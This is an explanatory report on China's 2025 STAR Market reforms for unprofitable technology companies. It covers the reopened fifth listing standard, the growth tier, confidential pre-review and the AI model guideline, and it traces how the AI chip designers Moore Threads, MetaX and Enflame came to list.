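# China's 2025 STAR Market reforms for unprofitable AI and chip companies

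## How unprofitable companies could list in Shanghai before June 2025

The STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies, opened in July 2019. Unlike the older mainland boards, it had rules from the start that let companies sell shares to the public before they had earned a profit. The authorities stopped applying this provision in 2023. On 18 June 2025 Wu Qing, chairman of the national securities regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), announced the "1+6" package of rules to revive it. The package reopened the "fifth listing standard", an old and disused way to qualify for a listing, and created a "growth tier" within the STAR Market for every company that is unprofitable when it lists, whichever standard it used. News reports often confuse the two. Makers of AI chips such as Moore Threads, which spend heavily for years before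 they turn a profit, had much to gain from both.

### Who decides on a listing

A company planning an initial public offering (IPO) first hires a sponsor, an investment bank that prepares the application and is responsible for its accuracy. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) then has five working days to decide whether to accept the application. Acceptance mainly confirms that the papers are complete, and the company must publish its draft prospectus the same day. Within 20 working days, the exchange's reviewers send a first round of questions, and they can keep asking until the replies satisfy them. They then send a report to the SSE's listing committee. Five members, including at least one expert in accounting and one in law, consider each case and agree on a joint opinion. They can postpone a case once, for up to two months. If the SSE concludes that the company qualifies, it sends the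 application to the CSRC, which decides whether to register the offering.

These steps come from a 2024 consultation draft of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's review rules, *上海证券交易所股票发行上市审核规则*. The draft gives the SSE and the CSRC three months in total, not counting the time the company takes to write its answers (up to three months), on-site inspections and several other kinds of pause.

China calls this a registration system. Under the older system, the CSRC itself approved or rejected every offering. When the SSE gives a favourable opinion, it is not supposed to be judging whether the shares are worth buying. Under rules issued in 2023, the CSRC still checks at registration mainly whether the company fits national industrial policy and the purpose of the board, according to the legal directory Chambers. The SSE can also end a review on those grounds without consulting its committee. Even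 a company that passes every numerical test therefore depends on what the authorities want from the market at the time.

### The five listing standards

An applicant has to meet one of five main standards. The table gives the thresholds from the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板股票上市规则* (2024), that year's draft revision of the STAR Market listing rules. Expected market value is the offer price multiplied by the number of shares after the offering.

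| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Other tests | Open to a loss-making company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Net profit in each of the last two years, at least 50 million yuan in total; or net profit in the last year and revenue of at least 100 million yuan | No |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the last year; research and development spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years | Yes |
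| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year; operating cash flow of at least 100 million yuan over three years | Yes |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year | Yes |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | Main business or product needs state approval; large market; interim results already achieved | Yes, even with no revenue |

The profit test uses the lower of net profit with non-recurring items and net profit without them. A one-off gain, such as from selling a building, therefore cannot help a company qualify under the first standard.

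Only the first standard requires a profit. A hypothetical chip designer with sales of 400 million yuan last year and a loss of 1 billion would meet the fourth standard at an expected market value of 3 billion yuan, regardless of the size of its loss. If it also spent 15% of its revenue on research, as almost any chip designer in that position would, it would qualify under the second standard at half that value. The third standard is harder for a loss-making company to meet because its operations must bring in more cash than they pay out. That can happen where much of the loss is depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment already paid for.

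The fifth standard is for companies that have little or nothing to sell yet. It sets no minimum revenue, but a company must be worth at least 4 billion yuan (about $558 million) and show evidence of progress. The only concrete milestone is for pharmaceutical companies, which need at least one core product with permission to enter phase II clinical trials, the stage at which researchers first test whether a drug works in patients. Companies in other fields must have "obvious technical advantages" and "meet the corresponding conditions", in the English wording of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Offering Requirements*. The rule does not define those conditions. The requirement for state approval also fits drugs much better than processors, which need no comparable official approval before they are sold. On paper, the fifth standard was open to any technology company with a high enough valuation,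 but only drug developers could tell in advance whether they qualified.

Separate thresholds apply to companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes and to "red-chip" companies, which do business mainly in China but are incorporated abroad. An unlisted company in either group can qualify with an expected market value of 10 billion yuan, or with 5 billion yuan and revenue of 500 million yuan. Red-chip companies must generally also show fast growth and have leading technology of their own.

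### What came of the rules by mid-2025

The drug developer Suzhou Zelgen Biopharmaceuticals became the first company to list while unprofitable, in January 2020. By mid-2025, 54 companies had done so. Each carried a "U" after its name on the trading screen, and 22 of them later reported a profit and lost the mark, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Answers Reporters' Questions on the Release of Supporting Business Rules*. The 54 had combined revenue of 174.5 billion yuan in 2024, and 26 of them had revenue of more than 1 billion yuan each. Zelgen was still losing money in 2024, though its loss of 138 million yuan was half that of the year before.

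Twenty of the 54 used the fifth standard. All 20 were biomedical companies, so no chip or AI company had used it. Qi's *Fifth Listing Standard Adds New Momentum* reports that 19 of them have won approval for 45 drugs and vaccines of their own, and that the group's 2024 revenue was 14.2 billion yuan, up 44% from the year before. That was only about 8% of the revenue of all 54. The other 34 companies listed under the second, third or fourth standard, or under the separate thresholds for red-chip companies, which the cancer drug maker BeiGene used.

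The exchange published its figures while presenting the 2025 reform, and they cover how the companies did, not how their investors did. According to a machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *China Reopens the Door for Loss-Making Tech Startups to Go Public* (2025), 22 of the 54 companies were trading below their offer price in mid-2025. (The number that became profitable is also 22, by coincidence.) By that count, investors who bought at the offering and held on had lost money on about two in five of the companies.

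### How the door closed in 2023

Registration had made listing much easier, first on the STAR Market and later on the other boards. In 2018, 105 companies listed on mainland exchanges, and in 2021, 524 did, according to 吴 (2023) in the newspaper *International Finance News*. Every offering takes money from investors, who might otherwise have put some of it into shares already trading. Few people mind this while prices are rising, but by the summer of 2023 Chinese share prices were falling and the economy was slowing.

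On 27 August 2023 the CSRC announced that it would tighten the pace of IPOs in stages, as part of a wider effort to revive the stock market. It gave no end date. *China companies' fundraising options narrow after IPO restrictions* (Shen and Wu, 2023) reported that more than 650 companies were then waiting to list in Shanghai and Shenzhen. One Shanghai banker told Reuters that the CSRC was again rationing IPOs to prop up share prices, which he or she took as proof that the registration system was "not genuine". Andrew Collier of Orient Capital Research expected the move to do little for share prices and to harm private companies that needed capital. The announcement also restricted further share sales by listed companies with continuing losses, which made it harder for some companies already on the STAR Market to raise money.

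The change had begun to affect loss-making applicants earlier. Caixin's *China's Money-Losing IPO Fever Breaks* (2023), published ten days before the announcement, reported that the two big exchanges had accepted no application from an unprofitable company since June 2022. That seems too strong, because the SSE accepted two fifth-standard applicants after that date: Wuhan Healthgen Biotechnology on 29 December 2022 and Shanghai Hanyu Medical Technology on 1 March 2023. Acceptances had probably become rare by then but had not stopped altogether.

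The last company to list under the fifth standard was Chongqing Genrix Biopharmaceutical, in June 2023, according to Yicai's *China Approves Star Market IPOs for More Unprofitable Tech Firms* (2025). The last unprofitable company to list under any standard was Suzhou Centec Communications, which designs chips for network switches. It began trading on 14 September 2023 and qualified under either the second or the fourth standard, according to Caixin (2025). After Centec, the STAR Market approved no more unprofitable companies. Listings by profitable companies also fell, but did not stop. New listings across China raised 67.4 billion yuan in 2024, about 81% less than in 2023, according to Yicai's *China Moves to Reopen IPO Path for High-Quality, Unprofitable Tech Startups* (2025).

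In a statement carried by China Daily, the CSRC denied that it had halted listings, saying that the exchanges were still accepting and reviewing applications and that the conditions for listing had not changed. It said the slower pace was meant to keep the market stable, and attributed the recent wave of withdrawn applications mainly to the companies' own problems, such as falling results. The CSRC was right about the written conditions, since the 2024 draft of the listing rules still contained the fifth standard, with its threshold of 4 billion yuan. In practice, however, the authorities had stopped letting companies list under it.

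The SSE began questioning Healthgen in January 2023, but the company did not have its hearing before the listing committee until 1 July 2025, according to a report republished by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025). The process took two and a half years from acceptance to hearing, although the rules allow the authorities three months. *Hanyu Medical Science and Technology Board Failure to Break through "Standard 5"* (Yang, 2024) reports that Hanyu Medical withdrew its application in January 2024, soon after another fifth-standard applicant withdrew. Because the closure existed only in practice, applicants could not know how long it would last, and the CSRC could reverse it without writing a new standard.

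### The first steps towards reopening

The official language changed first. In September 2023, the month of Centec's listing, China's leader Xi Jinping used the phrase "new quality productive forces" on a tour of the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. "Productive forces" is a Marxist term for labour and the tools and materials it uses. "New quality" refers to growth from advanced technology rather than from more workers, land and borrowed money. By spring 2024 the phrase was in the government's annual work report, and ministries and regulators were fitting their policies to it.

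The phrase "new quality productive forces" entered the STAR Market's rules in April 2024. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板企业发行上市申报及推荐暂行规定* (2024), which governs which companies sponsors may put forward, required sponsors to choose companies with a view to promoting these forces. It lists semiconductors and artificial intelligence in the first group of eligible industries. The phrase sets no threshold that a company can be measured against, but the CSRC used it to justify admitting unprofitable companies. The commission argued that companies of this kind need a lot of money and a long time to grow, and may fail, so a market meant to serve them has to accept some that lose money.

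That argument underlies the eight measures for the STAR Market that the CSRC issued on 19 June 2024. Xinhua's *China unveils new measures to deepen reform of STAR market* (2024) reported that the commission promised priority for companies with breakthroughs in new technologies and encouraged good technology companies to list before they made a profit. Wu Qing presented the measures in Shanghai and called for an atmosphere that "encourages innovation and tolerates failure". Much of the rest dealt with mergers, employee share schemes and the pricing of offerings. The SSE began a trial in which it discards the highest 3% of institutional bids, to stop a few bidders from pulling up the price. The CSRC also promised to pursue fraudulent listings and enforce the rules for delisting failed companies, according to Global Times' *China's securities regulator rolls out eight new measures*.

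Over the following year the SSE accepted applications from four unprofitable companies, including Eswin, which makes the silicon wafers on which factories build chips, and the chip designer OnMicro. Zhang (2025), in *First Anniversary of the "Eight Measures"*, reports that the four raised more than 16 billion yuan. Most or all of that must be money they hoped to raise, since Eswin did not get its clearance until 29 August 2025 and the number of unprofitable listings stayed at 54 throughout. Still, the SSE had resumed reviewing unprofitable companies well before the 2025 package, with the five standards unchanged.

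Meanwhile, China's AI chip designers had come to need more capital. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the limits to weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Buyers in China needed domestic substitutes, and the young companies designing them faced years of losses before they could supply any in large numbers.

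The signals became more direct in March 2025, when Wu Qing spoke of steadily putting a more inclusive listing system into practice at a press conference during the national legislature's annual session. The same month, the CSRC and the SSE changed the rules on share sales to let unprofitable companies offer larger allotments to funds that agreed to hold their shares for longer. But no company had been admitted under the fifth standard since Genrix.

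## What the June 2025 package changed

Wu Qing announced the package in a speech at the Lujiazui Forum, a yearly finance conference in Shanghai. He said new technologies were reaching the market faster, but China still had poor means of funding them and too little "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return. He wanted the national social security fund, insurers and industrial companies to buy more stakes in young companies. He also promised to remove the obstacles private funds face at every stage, from raising money to selling their holdings, according to a summary of the speech on the Taiwanese financial site Anue (陳, 2025). A stock market listing is one of the main ways these funds get their money back. While Shanghai kept loss-making companies out, funds that had backed them found it harder to sell their stakes and so had less reason to invest in others.

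Bank loans are a poor substitute for equity because a bank that lends to a young chip designer can earn only interest and may lose the loan, while a shareholder's gain has no limit. Gao Tingfan, an economist at Capital University of Economics and Business in Beijing, similarly argued in China Daily's *STAR Market reforms good for tech gains* that banks may not support original and disruptive innovation, so it has to rely on risk capital, especially from public share markets.

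All of this was already true in 2023, but the CSRC shut loss-making companies out anyway. In 2025, a spokesperson for the commission argued that the growth tier would steady the market's expectations and give regulators a more controllable space for experiments. Grouping the unprofitable companies together would also help investors recognise the risk. The Shanghai Stock Exchange pointed to the 54 companies that had listed while unprofitable, which had spent 163.9 billion yuan on research and development over six years. It conceded that shares in such companies carry more risk than most.

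The growth tier and the reopened fifth standard together make up the "1" of "1+6". The tier gives no company a way to list; it only attaches warnings and duties to those that list at a loss. The six further measures are:

1. A trial in which applicants can cite the stake of an experienced investor as evidence of their quality.
2. A trial of confidential pre-review for technology companies.
3. An extension of the fifth standard to more industries, including AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft.
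4. Support for unprofitable companies that want to raise money from their existing shareholders while the SSE is still reviewing their applications.
5. Better rules for further share sales by listed companies, and for deciding who counts as a strategic investor.
6. More investment products and tools for managing risk.

Wu also said that ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growing companies, would start using its own standard for unprofitable applicants. That standard is separate from the "1+6" package.

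The SSE published draft rules on the growth tier and pre-review on the day of the speech, took comments for a week and received just over 40. On 13 July 2025 it issued the final versions, along with a rule on senior investors, and all three took effect immediately.

### Entering and leaving the growth tier

Entry to the tier is automatic, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange set no extra threshold. The 32 companies that had listed while unprofitable and had not yet made a profit joined on 13 July. Newly registered companies join on their first day of trading. A company counts as unprofitable if the lower of its net profit before and after non-recurring items was negative in its last audited year before listing. This definition comes from the June draft of the exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板上市公司自律监管指引第5号*. Insight Lifetech, a medical device maker that joined the tier in February 2026, applied the same definition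 under the final rule in its listing notice.

Membership brings no money and no lighter treatment. The company's name is still followed by the "U" that marks unprofitable companies. Trading screens now add a second tag, "Cheng" for newly registered companies and "Cheng1" for existing ones, from the first character of the Chinese word for growth. In its annual report, the company must put a warning on the first page and explain why it is not yet profitable and how this affects its cash flow, hiring, research spending and ability to keep operating. It must also promptly disclose any setback that seriously harms its research or its prospects of earning a profit, and its sponsor must watch for such setbacks and press it to report them.

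Individual investors need 500,000 yuan in assets (about $70,000) and two years of investing experience, the same as on the rest of the STAR Market. Before buying shares in a newly registered company, ordinary investors must also sign a statement that lists the risks, including that the company may never become profitable and that its technology may fail. They don't have to sign one for the 32 existing companies, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Answers Reporter's Questions on the Release and Implementation of Supporting Business Rules*. The SSE exempted these companies to avoid disruption for existing shareholders.

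It drew the same line for leaving the tier. An existing company leaves when it makes its first profit after listing. A newly registered company has to meet one of two tests:

- a net profit in each of the last two years, adding up to at least 50 million yuan; or
- a net profit in the last year and revenue of at least 100 million yuan.

The 100 million yuan in the second test is revenue. China Daily's English report gives it as net profit, which would make the test far harder to meet.

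Suppose a newly registered drug developer earns its first profit, 20 million yuan, on revenue of 60 million. An existing company with the same results would leave the tier. The new company stays because it has only one profitable year and its revenue is too low. The next year it earns 25 million on revenue of 80 million, so its two-year profit is 45 million, 5 million short of the threshold. In the third year it earns 30 million on revenue of 95 million. Its profit over the last two years is then 55 million, so it leaves the tier.

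Under the new exit test, a company with more than 100 million yuan of revenue needs little more than a first profit to leave the growth tier. Most chip designers large enough to list have that much revenue. For example, a newly registered chip designer with revenue of 400 million yuan would leave after a single year with a profit of 1 million yuan. The SSE describes the new test as stricter, which is true for companies with very low sales.

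The June draft did not define net profit for the exit test. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's explanatory note to the final rule, the exchange accepted a suggestion to clarify the calculation. The note describes the test as meeting the first listing standard, which excludes one-off gains, so the exit test almost certainly excludes them too. If the chip designer reported a profit of 10 million yuan only because it had sold a building at a gain of 60 million, it would have a loss of 50 million under the test and would stay.

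A company that passes the test for leaving the tier must announce this with its annual report, and the SSE then generally moves it out within two trading days. Under the draft, a company stays in the tier if it fails to publish its annual report on time or if its auditor rejects the accounts or declines to give an opinion on them. If a company leaves and later corrections to its accounts show that it had not passed, it goes back into the tier.

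The first departures from the tier followed the 2025 results. In March 2026 the news site Huanqiu reported that six of the tier's 39 companies were due to leave. Five were existing companies, among them the AI chip designer Cambricon, which had made its first annual profit since listing in 2020. The sixth was Insight Lifetech, which had been trading for about five weeks. It had entered the tier because of its loss in 2024, but had already completed a profitable 2025 when its shares began trading. Because it had only one profitable year, it must have qualified to leave based on its revenue. The label lagged behind the company's results, so investors had to sign a warning about an unprofitable company after it had stopped losing money.

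### Pre-review

Pre-review lets some technology companies go through a round of questions in private before their draft prospectuses become public. Once a draft is public, competitors and customers can study the company's technology, suppliers and finances for months, even if the listing never happens. Technology companies had complained to the exchange about this. The SSE modelled pre-review on practice abroad.

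The June draft offered pre-review to any company that could suffer serious harm from disclosing its technology or listing plans too early. The final rule also requires the company to be working on "key core technology", or to be in some other special situation, and to show that it needs the procedure. "Key core technology" usually refers to technologies that China wants to be able to produce without foreign suppliers, so a maker of advanced chips has a better claim than most companies.

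Pre-review takes as much preparation as a formal application because the company submits the same documents after the same internal checks by its sponsor. The SSE questions the company as it would in a formal review, then gives it a non-binding opinion. The documents, questions and result stay secret. But if the SSE later accepts the company's formal application, the company must publish its pre-review replies on the same day as the prospectus, leaving out state and commercial secrets where the rules allow. It must also explain to the SSE what has changed between the two sets of documents.

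The Shanghai Stock Exchange's draft *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第7号* lets the exchange skip further questions when a company applies after a private review, provided that the company has updated its papers and nothing important has changed. The exchange has also promised to handle these applications faster. Much of the examination can therefore take place before the public knows that a company wants to list. Investors can read the questions and answers afterwards, but only for companies that go on to apply. A company that gives up after difficult questions in private leaves no public record, whereas Hanyu Medical's withdrawal in 2024 was public.

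The memory chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies was the first company to disclose that it had gone through pre-review, when the SSE accepted its formal application in December 2025.

### Senior professional institutional investors

A company with no profit and little revenue gives reviewers few numbers to judge it by. The SSE's answer is to let applicants under the fifth standard point to investors who have already risked their own money. To count as a senior professional institutional investor, a private equity fund, a government fund or a leading company in the industry has to meet three main conditions:

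- **Record:** in the past five years, at least five of the companies it invested in have listed on the STAR Market, or more than ten on major exchanges in China or abroad.
- **Stake:** it holds at least 3% of the applicant's shares or has invested more than 500 million yuan in it.
- **Time:** it has held that stake for at least 24 months before the application, without a break.

The investor must also be large, well run and independent of the applicant. A 3% stake in a company worth 4 billion yuan, the minimum under the fifth standard, is worth 120 million yuan. The alternative threshold of 500 million yuan matters mainly for companies worth more than about 17 billion yuan, where a 3% stake would cost more than 500 million.

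The applicant decides for itself whether it has such an investor, and its sponsor checks the claim. The SSE treats the stake as evidence that the market recognises the company and expects it to grow. Companies can still apply without such an investor, and having one does not speed up the review or lower the standard.

The holding period keeps out funds that buy in shortly before a listing to lend their name. It does less about the interest that longer-term funds have in the listing going ahead. A fund that has held shares for two years usually wants to sell them at some point, and a listing allows it to. The fund also judged the company at the price it paid, perhaps several years earlier, so its investment is little guide to whether the offer price is sensible for someone buying now.

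### Opening the fifth standard to AI

In June 2025, Wu named AI as one of the new industries for the fifth standard, but AI companies still could not tell what they had to achieve to qualify. Drug developers had a clinical trial milestone, and medical device makers had had their own guideline since June 2022, but companies in other fields had only the vague wording about technical advantages and interim results. The SSE has since clarified the requirements one industry at a time.

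The Shanghai Stock Exchange's rule for rocket companies, *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第9号*, requires a first successful launch that puts a payload into orbit on a medium or large rocket using reusable technology. Its rule for AI, Guideline No. 10 (*上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*), came in mid-June 2026, a year after Wu's speech. It applies only to companies whose main business is developing large AI models or providing services or applications based on them. The guideline covers both general-purpose models and models for a single industry, but not chips.

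The central condition is that the company has released at least one large model that is already in large-scale use when it applies. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) gives no number for "large-scale". Companies can show it with the number of users or devices, how often customers call the model, download rankings in the main AI communities, and examples of real business use. The exchange reasons that release and wide use show that the business model works, according to its *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set of Listing Standards* (2026).

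The other conditions are:

- **Technology:** a lead over others in the industry, supported by such things as the past year's rankings in major Chinese and foreign model evaluations, the model's robustness and safety, and progress on AI agents.
- **Approval:** all the official approvals, assessments and filings that the law requires before a company offers a model to the public.
- **Position:** a place near the top of the industry.
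- **Business:** a large market, a clear plan for making money and no serious doubt that the plan can work.
- **Compliance:** the rules on national security, data, privacy and intellectual property, and on technology exports where the company does business abroad.

Companies must still have an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, Shen reported in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. The Shanghai Stock Exchange has strengthened its language on senior investors. In July 2025 it called their stakes a reference for reviewers. In its explanatory note to Guideline No. 10, the exchange calls them an important factor in judging a company's position in the industry.

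The state approval requirement is now clear for AI models, because China already makes developers complete official procedures before offering certain models to the public. Processors still have no equivalent procedures, so chip designers gained nothing from the guideline.

Even among model developers, fairly few need the guideline. A developer with revenue of 200 million yuan that spends heavily on research can already use the second standard. The guideline helps a company whose model many people use but few pay for, such as one that gives its models away for download. A research laboratory that has raised billions but released nothing does not qualify, although it may need the money just as much. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of China's best-known model developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 instead of waiting for Shanghai's rules.

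### The first three companies

The first newly registered companies in the growth tier began trading on 28 October 2025, nearly eight months before the guideline for AI models. At the ceremony, Li Chao, a CSRC vice chairman, called the listings a solid step forward, according to Xinhua's *China unveils first batch of firms listed on SSE's sci-tech growth tier* (2025).

Two of the three companies used the fifth standard, and both were in biomedicine, a field it already covered. They were Wuhan Healthgen Biotechnology, which had waited through the whole closure, and BeBetter Medicine, a cancer drug developer from Guangzhou. The third, the silicon wafer maker Eswin, was the only chip company. It had enough revenue to qualify under the fourth standard, which had been in place since 2019.

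## How AI chip makers were listed under the new rules

The AI chip designers that followed Eswin onto the STAR Market did not need the fifth standard either. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in December 2025 and Enflame in September 2026. All three design processors for training and running AI models. They were making large losses, but they had hundreds of millions of yuan in revenue, enough to qualify under standards that had existed since 2019. They joined the growth tier because every company that lists at a loss has to. Their main benefit from the "1+6" package was the authorities' renewed willingness to approve companies like them.

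### Which parts of the package they used

Moore Threads chose the second standard, which tests both revenue and research spending. Its lawyers gave the figures in an opinion on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website. Revenue in 2024 was 438 million yuan, more than twice the minimum. Over three years, the company spent 3.81 billion yuan on research, or 626% of its revenue for that period, compared with the required 15%.

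MetaX chose the fourth standard, according to its draft prospectus published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange. That standard requires revenue of 300 million yuan, and MetaX had 743 million in 2024. Either company could have used the other's standard. Enflame's revenue was 722 million yuan in 2024 and 990 million in 2025, so it almost certainly used one of these two standards too. The fifth standard would have been harder for all three to use because it still has no clear conditions for chip designers.

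Moore Threads did not use the reopened fifth standard, though press coverage can give the impression that it did. Niu, in *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again*, a report for the state broadcaster CNR, noted that the listing committee cleared the company on the hundredth day after the reform package came out, and cited market observers who credited the reform with faster reviews. That same month, Yicai correctly separated Moore Threads, MetaX and the processor designer Zhaoxin from the fifth-standard applicants.

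The chip designers made little use of the other measures. Only applicants under the fifth standard can cite a senior professional institutional investor. The pre-review rule took effect on 13 July 2025, two weeks after the SSE accepted the applications of Moore Threads and MetaX, so it came too late for both. Moore Threads also does not seem to have raised money from its existing shareholders during the review. It had 400,028,217 shares in mid-2025 and exactly 70 million more at the end of the year, the same number it issued in its public offering.

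Moore Threads and Enflame were already preparing to list before the package was announced, so it did not prompt them to apply. Moore Threads' lawyers began work on the listing in September 2024. Its board approved the plan on 15 May 2025 and its shareholders approved it ten days later, more than three weeks before Wu Qing's speech. Enflame started even earlier, signing an agreement on 23 August 2024 for the investment bank CICC to help it prepare for a listing, according to the bank's filing. That was two months after the CSRC issued its eight measures for the STAR Market.

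The package probably changed what happened to the applications. The SSE had accepted Eswin's application before June 2025 but did not clear it until late August. Moore Threads applied after Eswin and got its answer in 88 days. Without the package, Moore Threads might well have waited in the same queue. This is hard to prove, because the CSRC had already begun to relax its position and might have relaxed it further anyway.

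### Moore Threads from application to trading

Zhang Jianzhong, a former general manager of Nvidia's China business, founded Moore Threads in Beijing in 2020. The company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same ability makes them good at running AI models. Moore Threads sells GPUs for both purposes, from graphics cards for personal computers to clusters of thousands of AI processors. It has no factories, so other companies make its chips.

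The SSE accepted Moore Threads' application on 30 June 2025 and began questioning the company on 17 July, according to Zhitong Finance's *Moore Thread Science and Technology Innovation Board IPO “Inquired”* (2025). The listing committee cleared the company on 26 September, and the CSRC registered the offering on 30 October, 122 days after acceptance. If the SSE and the CSRC kept to their three-month limit, the company's answers and any other pauses took about a month. Healthgen, by contrast, waited two and a half years for its hearing.

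Moore Threads sold 70 million new shares at 114.28 yuan each, raising 8 billion yuan, and trading began on 5 December. At the offer price, the company was worth about 53.7 billion yuan, roughly 36 times the minimum market value required under the second standard.

The company's finances show why it wanted the money. The figures below are in millions of yuan. They come from its audited accounts, which the Shanghai Stock Exchange published, and from the 2025 results the company released in April (Moore Threads, 2026).

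| Year | Revenue | Research spending | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | 1,116 | 1,894 |
| 2023 | 124 | 1,334 | 1,703 |
| 2024 | 438 | 1,359 | 1,618 |
| 2025 | 1,506 | 1,305 | 1,001 |

Revenue grew about 33-fold in three years, while research spending has hardly changed since 2023. The loss shrank because sales covered more of that spending, but research spending still equaled 87% of revenue in 2025.

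Growth was also uneven. In the first half of 2025 the company had revenue of 702 million yuan, more than in the previous three years combined. Revenue fell to 83 million in the third quarter, when the company lost 453 million, and recovered to 721 million in the fourth. The committee cleared the company four days before the third quarter ended. Reliance on a few buyers probably explains much of the swing, since the five largest customers accounted for more than 80% of revenue in every period the application covered.

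Moore Threads planned to spend the proceeds on working capital and three new designs: a chip for training and running AI models, a graphics chip, and an AI "system on a chip", which combines several kinds of processor in one. Its sponsor, CITIC Securities, expected the three projects to lose money while the chips were in development.

### Sanctions and the date of the first profit

Reviewers cannot judge a loss-making chip company by its profits, so they ask about what might make it profitable. For example, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) questioned the memory chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) during its pre-review. According to a document published by the SSE, the first round covered who controls the company, its products and competitors, its lack of profit and its forecasts, its customers, and its costs and margins. In the second round, the SSE asked again about control,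 forecasts, customers and margins. It also asked about research spending that the company records as an asset instead of an expense, which reduces the reported loss in the year the money is spent.

The forecasts for Moore Threads depended heavily on US policy. In October 2023 the United States put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. In an October 2025 letter published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange, CITIC Securities wrote that this limited the company's access to American materials, licensed designs and development tools. The company had changed its supply chain in response, but the bank warned that new suppliers might cost more and that further restrictions could, in an extreme case, sharply reduce revenue.

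The letter does not name the suppliers the company lost. A machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chip maker, which had produced the company's high-performance chips. Few factories can make such chips, so a replacement is hard to find.

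Because supply is scarce, Moore Threads has to order early and pay part of the price in advance. According to its accounts, these advance payments rose from 567 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 2.36 billion yuan in March 2026, partly because sales grew. A company that pays this way needs a lot of cash before it has any chips to sell, and it loses money if a supplier fails to deliver.

The company expected to break even in 2027 at the earliest, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first domestic GPU stock is here!* (2025). CITIC Securities warned that the company might not become profitable when management expected. The SSE and the CSRC approved the listing although neither problem had been solved. Under the registration system, the company's main duty was to disclose them.

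### A quarterly profit that would fail the exit test

Moore Threads reported a profit sooner than it had expected. In the first quarter of 2026, it made 29 million yuan on revenue of 738 million, after losing money in every quarter of 2025. But the result included 70 million yuan in government subsidies and 13 million in gains on financial investments. Without these and other non-recurring items, it would have lost 54 million yuan.

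This difference matters for the growth tier because the exit test almost certainly excludes non-recurring items. If all of 2026 looked like the first quarter, Moore Threads would have far more revenue than the test requires, but it would stay in the tier because it would still count as loss-making. Its shares would still be marked as those of an unprofitable company, even though it had reported a profit.

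The same measure showed a loss of 136 million yuan a year earlier, so the company's ordinary business was getting closer to breaking even. However, its operations used 1.49 billion yuan of cash in the quarter, almost twice as much as in the first quarter of 2025, mainly because it was buying supplies to expand production.

### MetaX

MetaX, a Shanghai company founded in September 2020, also designs GPUs. The SSE accepted its application on the same day as Moore Threads' application. MetaX had sales of only 426,400 yuan in 2022 because it did not start mass-producing its first AI chip until April 2023. Revenue reached 53 million yuan in 2023 and 743 million in 2024. By March 2025 it had sold more than 25,000 GPUs.

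MetaX's losses grew from 777 million yuan in 2022 to 1.41 billion in 2024. The company attributed them to heavy research spending, the cost of shares given to employees, and the long time customers take to test a new chip and adapt their software to it. In the first quarter of 2025, it lost another 233 million yuan on revenue of 320 million.

According to the draft prospectus, developers release new AI models every three to six months, but a chip takes two to three years to get from design to mass production. Every AI chip designer therefore has to guess years ahead what models will need, and pay for the work long before knowing whether the guess was right.

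MetaX planned to put 3.9 billion yuan from its offering into three projects. About 2.46 billion was for its second and third generations of general-purpose GPUs, 453 million for a chip that only runs trained AI models, and 991 million for research into newer GPU technology.

Like Moore Threads, the company depends on suppliers that US policy can cut off. It disclosed that it already faced restrictions on advanced chip manufacturing and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI processor with data. In 2024 it stocked up on materials as a precaution, which was one reason its operations used 2.15 billion yuan in cash that year, almost three times its revenue.

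MetaX's two largest customers in early 2025, which together brought in 68% of its sales, had not been among its top five in 2024. This turnover makes the company less dependent on any one buyer over time, but it also makes future orders hard to predict from past ones.

### Enflame and its largest customer

Enflame, founded in Shanghai in March 2018, is the oldest of the three. Chinese newspapers usually call it a GPU maker, but MetaX's prospectus groups Enflame with Huawei's chip subsidiary and Cambricon, whose processors are more specialised for AI and less flexible than GPUs.

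Enflame's review took longer than Moore Threads' review. The Shanghai Stock Exchange sent its first questions on 11 February 2026, starting with Enflame's products and competition, and later published the company's reply, dated 16 April. The listing committee cleared Enflame on 15 June, 124 days after the first questions, compared with 71 days for Moore Threads. Enflame spent about half of the 124 days preparing its first reply, so the exchange was not necessarily slower.

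The CSRC had approved Enflame's offering by 10 July. Chi (2026) reported in *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies as Enflame Technology lists* that Enflame began trading on 11 September, after selling 43.04 million shares at 142.18 yuan each. The company raised 6.1 billion yuan to develop and produce its fifth and sixth generations of AI chips.

Enflame is unusually dependent on one customer, the internet company Tencent. Tencent accounted for 83.8% of Enflame's revenue in 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Enflame wins IPO approval* (2026). Tencent and its affiliates also own 20.3% of the company and have invested 5.1 billion yuan in it over five funding rounds.

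The percentage implies that all other customers together paid Enflame about 160 million yuan in 2025. Without its main shareholder's orders, Enflame would therefore have had too little revenue to list under either the second or the fourth standard, the ones it could realistically use. The numerical tests apply regardless of who the customers are, so only reviewers can check for this dependence, through their questions.

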